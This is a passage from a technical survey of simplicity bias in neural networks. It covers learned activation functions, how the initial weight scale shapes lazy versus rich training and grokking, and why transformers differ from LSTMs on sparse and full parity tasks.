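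On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted trees (combinations of many decision trees). Tuning α in tanh(αz) or learning the activation removed the gap. Networks that learned a separate function to transform each raw input column before the first layer did best, and sometimes surpassed the trees. On a dataset about electricity prices, their output changed sharply at particular values of single columns, as a tree's does.

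How much complexity helped depended on the dataset. On a dataset of credit card defaults, accuracy peaked at low complexity and ReLU did quite well. On another credit dataset, accuracy peaked at high complexity and the learned activations gained more. The result for tanh(αz) is particularly informative because it has only one adjustable number, and the learning rate was divided by α. The column functions are harder to compare with ReLU because they add a tailored preprocessing step for each input. Their benefit may come as much from treating columns separately as from a preference for complex functions.

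#### Shortcuts

The researchers made the shortcut test harder by pairing each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that both halves of the image predicted the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than chance (10%). The researchers then learned two activations, one using validation data in which only the digit was informative and the other using data in which only the photograph was. Each activation made the network rely more on the half that was informative in its validation data.

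The shift was partial, as accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained without a shortcut. It was also temporary, as every network came to rely mainly on the digits with enough training. The most successful runs also used spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input. Teney and colleagues added it because a learned activation could lose its intended effect if the weights grew, as tanh can. The method also requires validation data in which the shortcut fails, because the search uses that data to determine which cue to favour.

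#### Arithmetic and delayed generalization

Networks trained on small arithmetic problems sometimes fit their training data early but begin to generalize only much later, which is called grokking. Teney and colleagues suspected that a mismatch between the target and the network's bias causes this delay. They trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 256 units on 80% of the possible inputs for each of 22 operations, such as addition modulo 27.

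The learned activations for modular addition resembled sine waves, with a frequency that depended on the modulus. On addition modulo 27, the network generalized about ten times sooner than with ReLU, and the long delay disappeared. When training continued, some of these networks lost accuracy on new inputs, but the ReLU networks did not. The researchers have no explanation for this.

The learned activations transferred better between operations than they had between image datasets. Averaged over the 22 operations, ReLU reached 19.9% accuracy, an activation learned on a single operation reached 54.0%, and one learned on all 22 together reached 61.5%. These operations suit a periodic function, and a single activation can capture what they have in common.

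### Learned activations in transformers

The 2025 experiments used small MLPs. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to GPT-2-style transformers. They replaced GELU with a spline and also replaced the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. During the search, several networks with different random weights shared the same splines, which again kept the splines from adapting to one network.

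On algorithmic tasks such as four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, transformers with the learned functions needed a third to a half as many training steps as standard ones. On the nested arithmetic, standard transformers fitted the training data but didn't reach perfect accuracy on new problems, while those with the learned functions did. Results also varied less between random starts. But the functions helped mainly on the task they were learned on or a close variant, such as addition with the digits reversed. On other tasks, many of them made the transformer perform worse than a standard one.

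The gains on language were small. On a dataset of simple children's stories, next-token accuracy changed by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points across 12 model sizes. The best activations looked like sine wavelets. Replacing the softmax did not help. Relative gains were larger on computer code than on ordinary text, and activations learned on one text or code dataset worked about equally well on the others.

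GELU is therefore a good general choice for language but a poor one for some kinds of arithmetic. These results are less clearly linked to simplicity than those of the MLP experiments, because greater speed and accuracy alone do not show that the new transformers prefer more complex functions. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the differences might disappear with more data.

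### Searching for activations that extrapolate

Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, looked for an activation that would help networks handle new kinds of input without being tied to one task. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs and an automatic test keeps the best ones. Starting from ReLU, it proposed new activations as short pieces of code. They trained small MLPs with each candidate on polynomials, waves and physics formulas over one range of inputs, and scored it by the error on a different range.

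Several of the best candidates combined a familiar activation with a wave:

GELU(z) + 0.1 · sin(z)

GELU(z) · (1 + sin(πz) / (2πz))

On the search problems, the average error outside the training range was 0.093 for ReLU, 0.079 for GELU, 0.069 for the product and 0.055 for the sum. Errors within the training range were much smaller and did not follow the same order.

The researchers then tried the functions in larger networks. On CLRS-30, a benchmark in which networks imitate classical algorithms on larger inputs than those they were trained on, the product scored 0.887, GELU 0.874 and ReLU 0.862. Scores on the ImageNet photo collection were close, with the product at 73.9%, GELU at 74.5% and ReLU at 73.5%. The sum, which had done better in the search, scored only 0.867 on CLRS-30. Of the functions they analysed closely, the one with the lowest search error was an elaborate function that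 used statistics of the whole batch of examples. It did worse than ReLU on all the larger tasks.

Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that the waves let a network store a pattern within the training range and retrieve it outside, since a sine repeats. Their measurements make this doubtful for the search problems, because the inputs to the activation mostly lay between −2 and 2. Over that range sin(z) completes less than two thirds of a cycle, so the added term bends GELU slightly but never repeats. As with the hat function, the part of the curve that a network uses depends on the size of its weights.

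## Initial weight scale and its effect on the trained function

Two networks with the same architecture, data and training method can both fit every training example and still give different outputs on new inputs, just because one started with larger weights. Smaller initial weights slow training but often lead to simpler trained functions, even in ReLU networks, where the weight scale hardly affects the function before training. The complexity of an untrained network therefore cannot fully explain what the trained network computes.

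### Lazy and rich training

The scale matters because it determines how far the weights have to move, relative to their size, to fit the data. Suppose that multiplying all of a network's weights by c multiplies its output by c^D, as in a ReLU network with D layers of weights and no biases. If the initial weights have size α, the slope of the output with respect to each weight is proportional to α^(D−1). Changing the output by a fixed amount then takes a weight change proportional to 1/α^(D−1). As a fraction of the initial weights, this change is proportional to

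1 / α^D

In a two-layer network, making α ten times as large makes the fraction 100 times smaller.

When the fraction is tiny, the network stays close to a linear approximation around its initial weights θ₀:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(θ₀, x)

In the lazy regime, the gradients ∇f(θ₀, x) act as fixed features of the input x, and training only changes how the network combines them. The neural tangent kernel, which uses these gradients to measure how similar two inputs are, stays constant. In the rich regime, the gradients change during training, so the network can develop features that suit the data.

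Early work linked lazy training to very wide networks. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, credit Chizat and colleagues with showing that, under some technical conditions, a large enough initial scale causes lazy training at any width. But in the matrix factorization model that Woodworth and colleagues studied, the transition between the lazy and rich regimes still depends on the width k, and occurs when the initial outputs are about 1/√k in size. A wider model therefore has to start with smaller outputs to train in the rich regime.

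### From the smallest L2 norm to the smallest L1 norm

Woodworth and colleagues found a model simple enough to solve exactly at every scale. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, but each weight is a difference of two squares:

f(x) = Σ w_i · x_i, with w_i = u_i² − v_i²

Training adjusts u_i and v_i, which all start at α. Every w_i therefore starts at 0, so the untrained model computes the zero function for any α.

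Gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error gives

du_i/dt = −g_i · u_i and dv_i/dt = g_i · v_i

where g_i is 4 times the sum, over the training examples, of the current error times input i. Whenever u_i grows by some factor, v_i shrinks by the same factor, so their product stays at α² throughout training. Solving the two equations gives

w_i = 2α² · sinh(Σ_n ν_n · x_n,i)

Here x_n,i is input i of example n, and ν_n depends on the errors on that example throughout training. The function sinh(s) = (e^s − e^−s)/2 is close to s when s is small and grows exponentially when s is large.

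Take a single training example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2. The model fits it perfectly whenever 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, which leaves a whole line of solutions. The formula picks out one of them:

w₁ = 2α² · sinh(2ν) and w₂ = 2α² · sinh(ν)

If α is large, ν has to be small, and sinh is then nearly linear. This makes w₁ twice w₂, and the constraint gives (0.8, 0.4). That is the point on the line closest to zero, so it has the smallest L2 norm, √(w₁² + w₂²). If α is small, ν has to be large. The ratio w₁/w₂ equals 2 · cosh(ν), which grows without limit, so the solution tends to (1, 0). This point has the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Solving the equations for several scales shows the transition:

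| α | w₁ | w₂ | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.873 | 0.253 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues prove that if the model fits the data, it has found the solution that minimizes

α² · Σ q(w_i / α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

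Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, which gives the L2 norm. For large z, it grows like |z| · log|z|, which gives the L1 norm as α shrinks.

The L1 solution is simpler in that it uses fewer inputs, and this can determine whether the model generalizes. If only r of d inputs affect the target, finding them takes on the order of r · log d examples with the smallest-L1 solution and on the order of d with the smallest-L2 solution.

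Reaching the L1 solution can take an extremely small α. If the constraint is w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1, the two inputs are almost equally useful, and w₂ shrinks only as α^0.2, so reducing it to 0.01 takes an α of about 10⁻¹⁰. A deeper network can get as close with a much larger α. With cubes in place of squares, which corresponds to a three-layer network, Woodworth and colleagues' formula gives the same w₂ at an α of about 0.03. But small scales also slow training, because the gradient approaches zero as the weights do.

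### The same transition in ReLU networks

Woodworth and colleagues also varied the initial weight scale of ordinary networks. A ReLU network with one input and 10,000 hidden units joined its training points with straight lines when its initial weights were small, and with smooth curves resembling cubic splines when they were large. The straight lines are simpler in that they need fewer ReLU units, but the smooth curves may have a lower Fourier complexity because the corners between straight lines contain high frequencies.

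The researchers trained ReLU networks with 5,000 hidden units on the MNIST digits until they fitted all the training images. The test error was about 1.4% when the initial weights were at most twice the standard size, and about 2.4% when they were 50 or more times that size. Training only the output layer, with the hidden layer frozen at its random values, gave 2.7%, so networks with very large initial weights did little better than networks that could not learn features. A convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs showed a similar pattern. In all these experiments the standard scale was near the edge of the lazy regime, and networks near that edge generalized well and still trained easily.

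### Training that adds units one at a time

When training starts from very small weights, the loss often falls in steps, with long plateaus between sudden drops. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, trace the plateaus to saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero although the loss still falls in some directions. Their theory covers layers of the form

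f(x) = Σ φ(x; u_i) · v_i

where u_i and v_i are the input and output weights of unit i. What counts as a unit depends on the architecture:

| Architecture | Unit | What increases in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | hidden neuron | rank of the weights |
| Fully connected, ReLU | hidden neuron | number of kinks in the function |
| Convolutional | filter | number of filters in use |
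| Self-attention | attention head | number of heads in use |

The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in it. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel, each with its own weights. Complexity here is the smallest number of units the architecture needs to express the function, so a function may be simple for one architecture and complex for another.

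The saddles come from smaller networks. Suppose a network with one unit has reduced its loss as far as it can. Adding a second unit with zero weights leaves the function unchanged, and in these architectures the gradient is still zero. The same holds if the second unit copies the first unit's input weights and takes over part of its output weight. The wider network usually has a saddle at this point, because moving the second unit's weights away from zero or from the copied values could reduce the loss further.

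A wide network can also behave like a narrow one for a long time. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so their weights stay identical and the pair is equivalent to a single unit.

Random weights are never exactly identical or exactly zero, but uneven growth can bring them close to such an arrangement. In a linear network with small weights, the weights grow along several directions at once, at rates s₁, s₂ and so on that depend on how strongly the inputs and targets are correlated in each direction. If the weights start at size ε, then by the time the fastest component reaches a size of about 1, the second has a size of about

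ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

With ε = 0.001 and s₁ twice as large as s₂, this is about 0.03. All the units then point in nearly the same direction, and the network acts as if it had one unit.

In linear attention, a simplified version without the softmax, the unevenness is between units. Growth there resembles dv/dt = v², whose solution is

v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

If two heads start at 0.0010 and 0.0008, the second is still only at 0.004 when the first reaches 1. So one head learns first while the others stay close to zero.

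These mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed in simulations. Adding heads to linear attention shortens the plateaus because the largest starting values are then closer together, while adding units to a linear fully connected network makes little difference. Making all the correlations equally strong removes every plateau except the first in the fully connected network, but not in linear attention.

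Larger initial weights shorten the plateaus in both. Training then passes farther from the saddles, and with large random weights the stages generally disappear. But plateaus can occur without small weights. In a linear network that started from large, low-rank weights plus a little noise, the loss fell at once and then went through plateaus. The effect depends on how close the weights are to an arrangement in which the network acts like a narrower one, and small random weights are the usual way to get there.

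The analysis of how training moves between saddles applies only to two-layer networks in which φ is a simple polynomial in the weights, though simulations of some deeper networks also showed stages. Tanh networks are a likely exception. Tanh is almost linear when the weights are small, so the units begin to align as in a linear network, but they stop being equivalent to a single unit as they grow.

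#### Deep ReLU networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analysed how deep ReLU networks leave the first saddle, where all weights are zero. If the initial weights are small enough, their proportions settle before their overall size grows much, so the network leaves the saddle along a nearly fixed direction.

The researchers prove that in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, the later layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds every other by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4), which grows slowly (ℓ^(1/4) is 2 at layer 16 and 3 at layer 81). The ReLU also has less effect in deeper layers. The first layers can have a higher rank. For one small dataset in the paper, the first layer has rank two and the rest have rank one.

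Bantzis and colleagues therefore propose a different complexity measure for deep ReLU networks, the bottleneck rank, which is the smallest k for which the function can be computed by first reducing the input to k numbers and then computing the output from those alone. They conjecture that training increases the bottleneck rank step by step, but their proofs cover only the first escape. Gradient descent could also escape along a slower direction, which the theorem does not cover.

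If training does proceed this way, it favors simple functions because it stops adding units once the network fits the data. Networks that start with large weights can fit the data without going through these stages.

### Large weights and delayed generalization

The effect of a large initial scale can be temporary. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) used large initial weights to produce grokking (delayed generalization) on tasks where it does not normally occur.

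Their explanation rests on the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. For each norm, they found the weights with the lowest training loss and measured the test loss there. The training loss is high when the norm is too small and close to zero above a certain point, so its curve looks like an L. The test loss is lowest at an intermediate norm w_c and rises on both sides, like a U. A network that starts above w_c quickly finds weights that fit the training data but generalize badly. It then depends on something else to shrink its weights, usually weight decay, which reduces every weight by a small fraction at each step. With weight decay λ and initial norm w₀, this takes a time of about

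ln(w₀ / w_c) / λ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay.

Liu and colleagues tested how initial weight scale and weight decay affect generalization in tanh networks trained to imitate another tanh network of the same shape. Networks that started at half the standard scale generalized quickly with any weight decay. Those that started at twice the standard scale never generalized without weight decay, generalized late with a little, and generalized sooner with more. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay, but the time to fit the training data did not depend on it.

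Delayed generalization also appeared in ReLU networks on MNIST, but only when the researchers cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. An LSTM that classified film reviews, with initial weights at six times the standard scale, fitted 1,000 training reviews within about 100 steps but began to generalize only after about 1,000 steps. When the researchers took a transformer that normally groks modular addition and held its weight norm at 0.8 times the standard initial value, the delay almost disappeared.

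In the model with u and v, weight decay can undo the effect of a large initial scale. It makes the product u_i · v_i, which otherwise stays at α², shrink as α² · e^(−2λt). It also penalizes u_i² + v_i², which is at least |w_i| for a given w_i. Slight weight decay therefore moves the model towards the smallest L1 norm from any starting scale. In the example above, a model with a large α would first fit the data near (0.8, 0.4) and then drift slowly towards (1, 0).

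Networks can also generalize late without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues (2024), as summarized in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), describe grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training and produced it with plain gradient descent. In their account, the training set has to be large enough for the network to find useful features eventually, but small enough for it to reduce the training loss without them at first. Liu and colleagues also found that a network trained without weight decay to predict a property of molecules generalized late when its initial weights were three times the standard scale. They attribute this to implicit regularization, meaning some tendency of the training method itself.

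### Transformers that memorize or compose

In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the question is whether the initial scale affects how transformers combine operations they have learned. Each input contains a number and two symbols, and each symbol stands for an operation:

| Symbol | Operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | add 5 |
| 2 | add 1 |
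| 3 | subtract 2 |
| 4 | subtract 8 |

The transformer has to apply the two operations in order. Of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols, 14 appeared in training with correct answers. The pair (3, 4) appeared with a deliberately wrong rule, subtracting 6 instead of 10, and the pair (4, 3) did not appear. Given 50 followed by (4, 3), a transformer that composes the two operations answers 40, while one that applies the (3, 4) rule to (4, 3) answers 44.

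The researchers drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/n^γ for a layer with n inputs. A larger γ therefore means smaller weights. For example, with 256 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces the standard deviation from 1/16 to 1/64. Transformers with small initial weights composed the operations, while those with larger weights gave the mirror-image answer. With still larger weights, deep transformers did badly even on pairs from training. GPT-2 showed the same trend. For each scale and each of the two answers, the researchers kept the best of nine learning rates, so the results show which answers are possible at a given scale more than how often each occurs.

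Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain the results by how much a network has to learn for each solution. Composing requires four operations, treating mirror-image pairs as equal requires ten rules (one for each unordered pair), and memorizing requires a separate entry for every example. In their explanation, a network that starts with small weights has to build up its capacity during training and can stop once it has learned the four operations. In the trained transformers that started with small weights, many of the first-layer units that compute queries had nearly parallel input weights, and the vectors for the numbers were in numerical order, which supports this explanation. Neither pattern appeared in the transformers that started with larger weights.

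The paper also compares smaller and larger initial weights on more realistic tasks, including one in which a network translates commands such as "turn left" into actions. The networks with smaller initial weights again did better on new combinations, but they also had more weight decay, ten times as much in one of the tasks, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of scale. In follow-up work, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) recommends combining small initial weights with larger weight decay, and *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) applies both to pretraining language models.

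*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) varied them separately on a similar task. Each of eight symbols stood for a random rearrangement of 16 items, and a two-layer transformer had to apply two rearrangements in a row. Training covered 45 of the 64 pairs. Ali's scale factor multiplies the standard deviation 1/√n, so here a larger factor means larger initial weights.

Without weight decay, accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed between 13% and 17% at every scale. With a suitable amount of weight decay, accuracy was highest at scale factors between 0.8 and 1.1 and lower at smaller factors. In a separate test with 12 random starts per scale, all 12 networks reached at least 84% accuracy at a factor of 1.1, but only 8 of 12 exceeded 50% at a factor of 0.5.

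The timing of weight decay also affected accuracy. Applying it during one well-timed quarter of training gave 93% accuracy, compared with 91% for applying it throughout. Applying it only during the first quarter gave 15%, but starting that quarter 100 steps later raised the average to 61%.

A smaller initial scale is therefore not always better. Ali's simplified theory suggests that the composing solution grows at a rate proportional to the square of the scale, while memorization grows at a rate independent of the scale. Training may therefore end before a network with very small initial weights learns to compose. Woodworth and colleagues describe the same conflict between generalization and speed, and it may explain why the best scale differs between the two tasks.

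### Whether complexity at the start causes complexity at the end

Large initial weights could make a trained network complex by making training lazy, or by making the initial function complex if traces of that function survive training. In the model with u and v, only the first is possible, because the initial function is zero at every scale. In the tanh networks with large σ_w, both could contribute.

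Ramasinghe and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Does Initialization Affect Generalization?*, argue that the initial function matters in its own right. They prove that, in any model whose output varies smoothly with its weights, gradient descent with very small steps changes sufficiently high frequencies arbitrarily slowly. Very high frequencies that are present at the start therefore remain after training and harm generalization. The reason lies in how a small training step of size η changes the function:

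change in f(x) = −η · Σ_n (error on example n) · K(x, x_n)

In the lazy regime, the neural tangent kernel K does not change during training, so the trained function is exactly the initial function plus a correction built from K. As a function of x, K has smaller components at higher frequencies. If the initial function oscillates too fast for this correction to match, training fixes its values at the training points by adding slower waves and leaves the fast oscillation in place between those points.

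Teney and colleagues disagree with the causal claim in *Neural Redshift*. They regard complexity before and after training as two effects of a common cause, the architecture. To test this, they started ReLU networks from weights that already computed a complex function. They report that training still led to simple functions, so a complex start is not enough to produce a complex result. But ReLU networks may be a favorable case for their argument, because training could easily disturb the finely adjusted weights that these networks need for a complex function. A sine network with large weights still oscillates rapidly after almost any small change to them. The same test on sine or tanh networks would be more informative.

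*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* suggests that the answer depends on the training method. It measures how much test accuracy varies with the initial scale when everything else stays the same. The main experiments trained a nine-layer convolutional network with residual connections on CIFAR-10, from 25 scales between 0.1 and 2.5. The table gives the difference in average test accuracy between the best and the worst scale, for batches of 128 images:

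| Training method | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong L2 penalty | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Well-tuned standard recipe | 0.0 |

An L2 penalty adds the squared weights to the loss and, with SGD, has the same effect as weight decay. In the first row, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although all the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this difference. The standard recipe, which combines a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

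The paper explains these results with conserved quantities like the product u_i · v_i. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves them, so they still reflect the initial scale however long the network trains. With learning rate η, batch size b and penalty λ, SGD noise removes this dependence at a rate of about η²/b per step, an L2 penalty at about ηλ, and Adam at about η. These rates come from simplified linear models, but they fit the data fairly well. For SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the noise rate adds up to only about 0.01 over 5,000 passes. With an L2 penalty, the difference in accuracy nearly disappeared once the penalty rate had added up to about 5.

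The paper concludes that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the untrained network. Its experiments do not establish this, because they measure accuracy, not the complexity of the learned functions. The networks also use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and spread over the batch. This largely cancels the effect of the weight scale, so a network with an initial weight scale of 2.5 starts out computing much the same kind of function as one with a scale of 0.1.

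The scale still changes the effective size of the training steps in such a network. If the weights are *a* times as large, their gradients are *a* times smaller, so each SGD step changes the weights by a fraction that is *a*² times smaller. This fraction is 625 times smaller at a scale of 2.5 than at 0.1. Adam's steps depend little on the size of the gradients, which reduces the factor to 25 and may partly explain why Adam is less sensitive to the initial scale.

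We would also expect no difference between scales if the bias came from the architecture, as Teney and colleagues propose. Training can erase the initial scale, but it leaves the activation function, residual connections and normalization in place.

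## Transformers and recurrent networks on bit strings and other short sequences

On short bit strings, transformers tend to compute less sensitive functions than recurrent networks, both before and after training. Before training, the gap is large if the weights are large, but much smaller at the weight scales used in practice. Trained transformers do better than LSTMs on many functions that depend on only a few bits of a long string, but worse on the parity of the whole string. Whether a preference for low sensitivity helps depends on the target function and on the kind of noise in the data.

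### Sensitivity before training

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the normalized sensitivity of untrained transformers and recurrent networks, mostly on strings of 20 bits. They drew the weights in four ways, where d is the number of hidden units:

| Sampling | Weights | Biases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | between −10 and 10 | same as weights | transformers far below LSTMs |
| Gaussian | standard deviation 10 | same as weights | transformers far below LSTMs |
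| Xavier normal | standard deviation 1/√d | 0 | both low, transformers somewhat lower |
| Xavier uniform | uniform, on the Xavier scale | 0 | both low, transformers somewhat lower |

The architecture's effect therefore depends on the weight scale. Even with large weights, LSTMs were less sensitive than functions chosen uniformly at random, whose sensitivity is close to 1/2, so LSTMs also have a simplicity bias by this measure, but a weaker one.

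With uniform sampling, adding layers raised the sensitivity of both architectures, but even 12-layer transformers were much less sensitive than one-layer recurrent networks. Widening a transformer or lengthening its input lowered its sensitivity. LSTMs stayed sensitive at every width and at input lengths of up to 200 bits.

Transformers and LSTMs also differ in their activation functions. An LSTM applies tanh and logistic functions at every step, so on a string of 20 bits it resembles a deep tanh network, which becomes chaotic when its weights are large. The MLPs inside the original transformer use ReLU, which is insensitive to weight scale, and layer normalization cancels much of the remaining effect of scale. Testing transformers with tanh units would help separate the effect of attention from that of the activation function.

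Large weights do affect attention, because they make the attention scores large and the softmax then puts nearly all the attention on one position. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw this in their random transformers and suggest that it may contribute to the low sensitivity. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) also found that untrained transformers have a sensitivity near zero on most inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer a theorem as an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

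Bhattamishra and colleagues also searched random networks for one function, the parity of five bits. There are 2^32 Boolean functions of five bits, about 4.3 billion. Among 10 million small LSTMs with uniformly drawn weights, about one in 30,000 computed parity, roughly 140,000 times the rate expected if functions were chosen uniformly. None of 10 million transformers computed it. If transformers computed parity as often as these LSTMs, the sample should have contained about 330 examples. But 10 million uniformly chosen functions would probably not have included parity either, so it remains unclear whether transformers compute it less often than a uniform choice would.

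### Training on random labels

To compare trained networks, Bhattamishra and colleagues created datasets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings and chose each label by a coin flip. They trained transformers and LSTMs of similar size, starting from Xavier initialization, until the networks fitted every example. Because the labels are random, the data give no reason to prefer either output on a new string.

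Both architectures computed increasingly sensitive functions as training went on. Once they had fitted all the examples, the transformers were consistently less sensitive than the LSTMs. Both started from the weight scale at which they had differed only somewhat, so the result shows that the difference also matters for networks trained in the usual way.

The training data place almost no lower limit on sensitivity. There are about 10^12 strings of 40 bits. A function that returns 0 everywhere except on the roughly 500 training strings with label 1 fits the data perfectly, and its normalized sensitivity is about one in a billion. The difference between transformers and LSTMs must therefore come from the networks and how they train. But describing this low-sensitivity function takes a list of roughly 500 strings, so lower sensitivity in this test does not necessarily mean lower Kolmogorov complexity.

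### Full parity and sparse parity

The clearest contrast between the architectures comes from two versions of parity. In full parity, the label depends on all 40 bits. In sparse parity, it depends on 4 of the 40 bits, and the network has to discover which ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on 30,000 examples of each, with a wide search over network sizes and learning rates:

| Target | Normalized sensitivity | Transformers | LSTMs |
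|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | 1 | do not learn it | generalize well |
| Parity of 4 bits among 40 | 0.1 | generalize well | fit the training data, near chance on new strings |

Sparse parity is hard to learn even though it has low sensitivity. There are 91,390 ways to choose 4 bits from 40, and the parity of any wrong choice agrees with the target on exactly half of all strings. A network that outputs the parity of three of the four correct bits therefore does no better than chance, so the gradient contains little information about which bits are relevant. The number of steps that gradient-based methods need grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the string length and k is the number of relevant bits.

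Another experiment combined both tasks in one dataset. The first bit of each 30-bit string determined whether the label was the parity of the whole string or of four particular bits. The LSTMs fitted all the training examples. On new strings, they were almost always right about full parity but at chance on sparse parity, so they must have memorized the sparse half of the training set. The transformers were nearly perfect on sparse parity but at chance on full parity. Their training accuracy stopped at about 75%, as expected if they had learned one half of the data and could only guess on the other.

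This contrast could be due to the sensitivity of the targets or to the way each architecture handles its input. Full parity suits an LSTM because it can process every position the same way. For sparse parity, it also has to track its position in the string to ignore the irrelevant bits, whereas a transformer can attend directly to the four relevant positions. Bhattamishra and colleagues accept that the sparse tasks may suit transformers better, and suggest that earlier studies overestimated LSTMs by testing them on tasks that suit recurrence.

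Learnable position vectors did not help the LSTMs with sparse parity. Neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training, or an L2 penalty. Moderate amounts of either slowed training but still led to overfitting, and larger amounts kept the LSTMs from fitting the data at all.

The contrast appears only on longer strings, since both architectures learned both kinds of parity with up to 20 bits. Transformers could learn sparse parity with 4 relevant bits among 40 from as few as 2,500 examples, but overfitted in every run with 1,000. With 5 relevant bits among 100, the researchers could not get them to generalize well. The researchers trained both architectures with Adam because neither learned either kind of parity with SGD.

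### Noisy labels and other sparse functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues flipped 5% to 20% of the training labels for sparse parity to test whether transformers and LSTMs would fit the wrong labels. The transformers reached perfect accuracy on clean test data, while their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, which was about 90% when 10% were flipped. Some of them began to fit the wrong labels when training continued for much longer. The LSTMs again fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and stayed at chance on new strings.

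The pattern extends to functions that are much easier to learn than parity:

- **Sparse majority.** The label is the more common value among 5 relevant bits, in strings of 50 to 200 bits.
- **Dictator functions.** The label is a copy of one bit, in strings of 100 to 700 bits.
- **Random sparse functions.** The label depends on 5 relevant bits through a randomly chosen table of 32 outputs.

With 10% to 30% label noise, transformers reached nearly perfect accuracy on sparse majority and dictator functions. LSTMs generalized well up to a certain string length, but on longer strings their accuracy fell below 75%, even though they fitted all the training labels. On ten random functions that each depended on 5 of 50 input bits, with 10% noise, only the transformers generalized perfectly.

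The dictator results show that the LSTMs' trouble with long strings cannot come only from the special difficulty of parity. A dictator function's label depends on a single bit, so a network can make progress without first finding several relevant bits.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with MLPs instead of LSTMs, training them to compute the parity of half the bits in a string. Transformers again coped better with noisy labels, while MLPs often fitted the noise. But with clean labels and enough data, MLPs learned the parity for longer strings than transformers did. With 80,000 examples, they did so reliably for strings of up to 22 bits.

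The transformers struggled partly because they trained slowly. On 18-bit strings with 80,000 examples, their training accuracy was only 50.6% after 10,000 steps, but they reached 100% on both training and test data after 100,000. With only 10,000 steps, they did better with 8,000 examples than with 80,000, because they could repeat each example more often. A transformer that fails to learn a parity function may therefore need more steps.

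Paren's comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs. The transformers also used dropout and weight decay, which can both make it harder to memorize wrong labels, while the MLPs used neither.

### Where the transformers' advantage disappears

Bhattamishra and colleagues report two results that do not support their hypothesis that a stronger simplicity bias helps transformers generalize. For the first, they created strings of variable length by inserting a third symbol, 2, at random places in the inputs to the sparse parity and sparse majority tasks. The 2s do not affect the correct label, so 1001 and 12002212 have the same label. These functions still depend on only a few of the original bits, and the researchers describe the functions' sensitivity as low in an informal sense.

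Transformers and LSTMs performed about equally on these tasks. Both generalized on strings of up to about 40 symbols for parity and 100 for majority, but not on longer ones. Transformers did better only when string lengths varied very little.

If low sensitivity were the main reason for the transformers' success, their advantage should have survived the change. A better explanation may be that the inserted symbols move the relevant bits. In a string of fixed length, a transformer can learn to attend to, say, position 7. With insertions, it first has to count the original bits before each position, which removes its advantage over a network that reads in order.

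The second negative result comes from SST and IMDB, two collections of film reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable. Both architectures again became more sensitive during training, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

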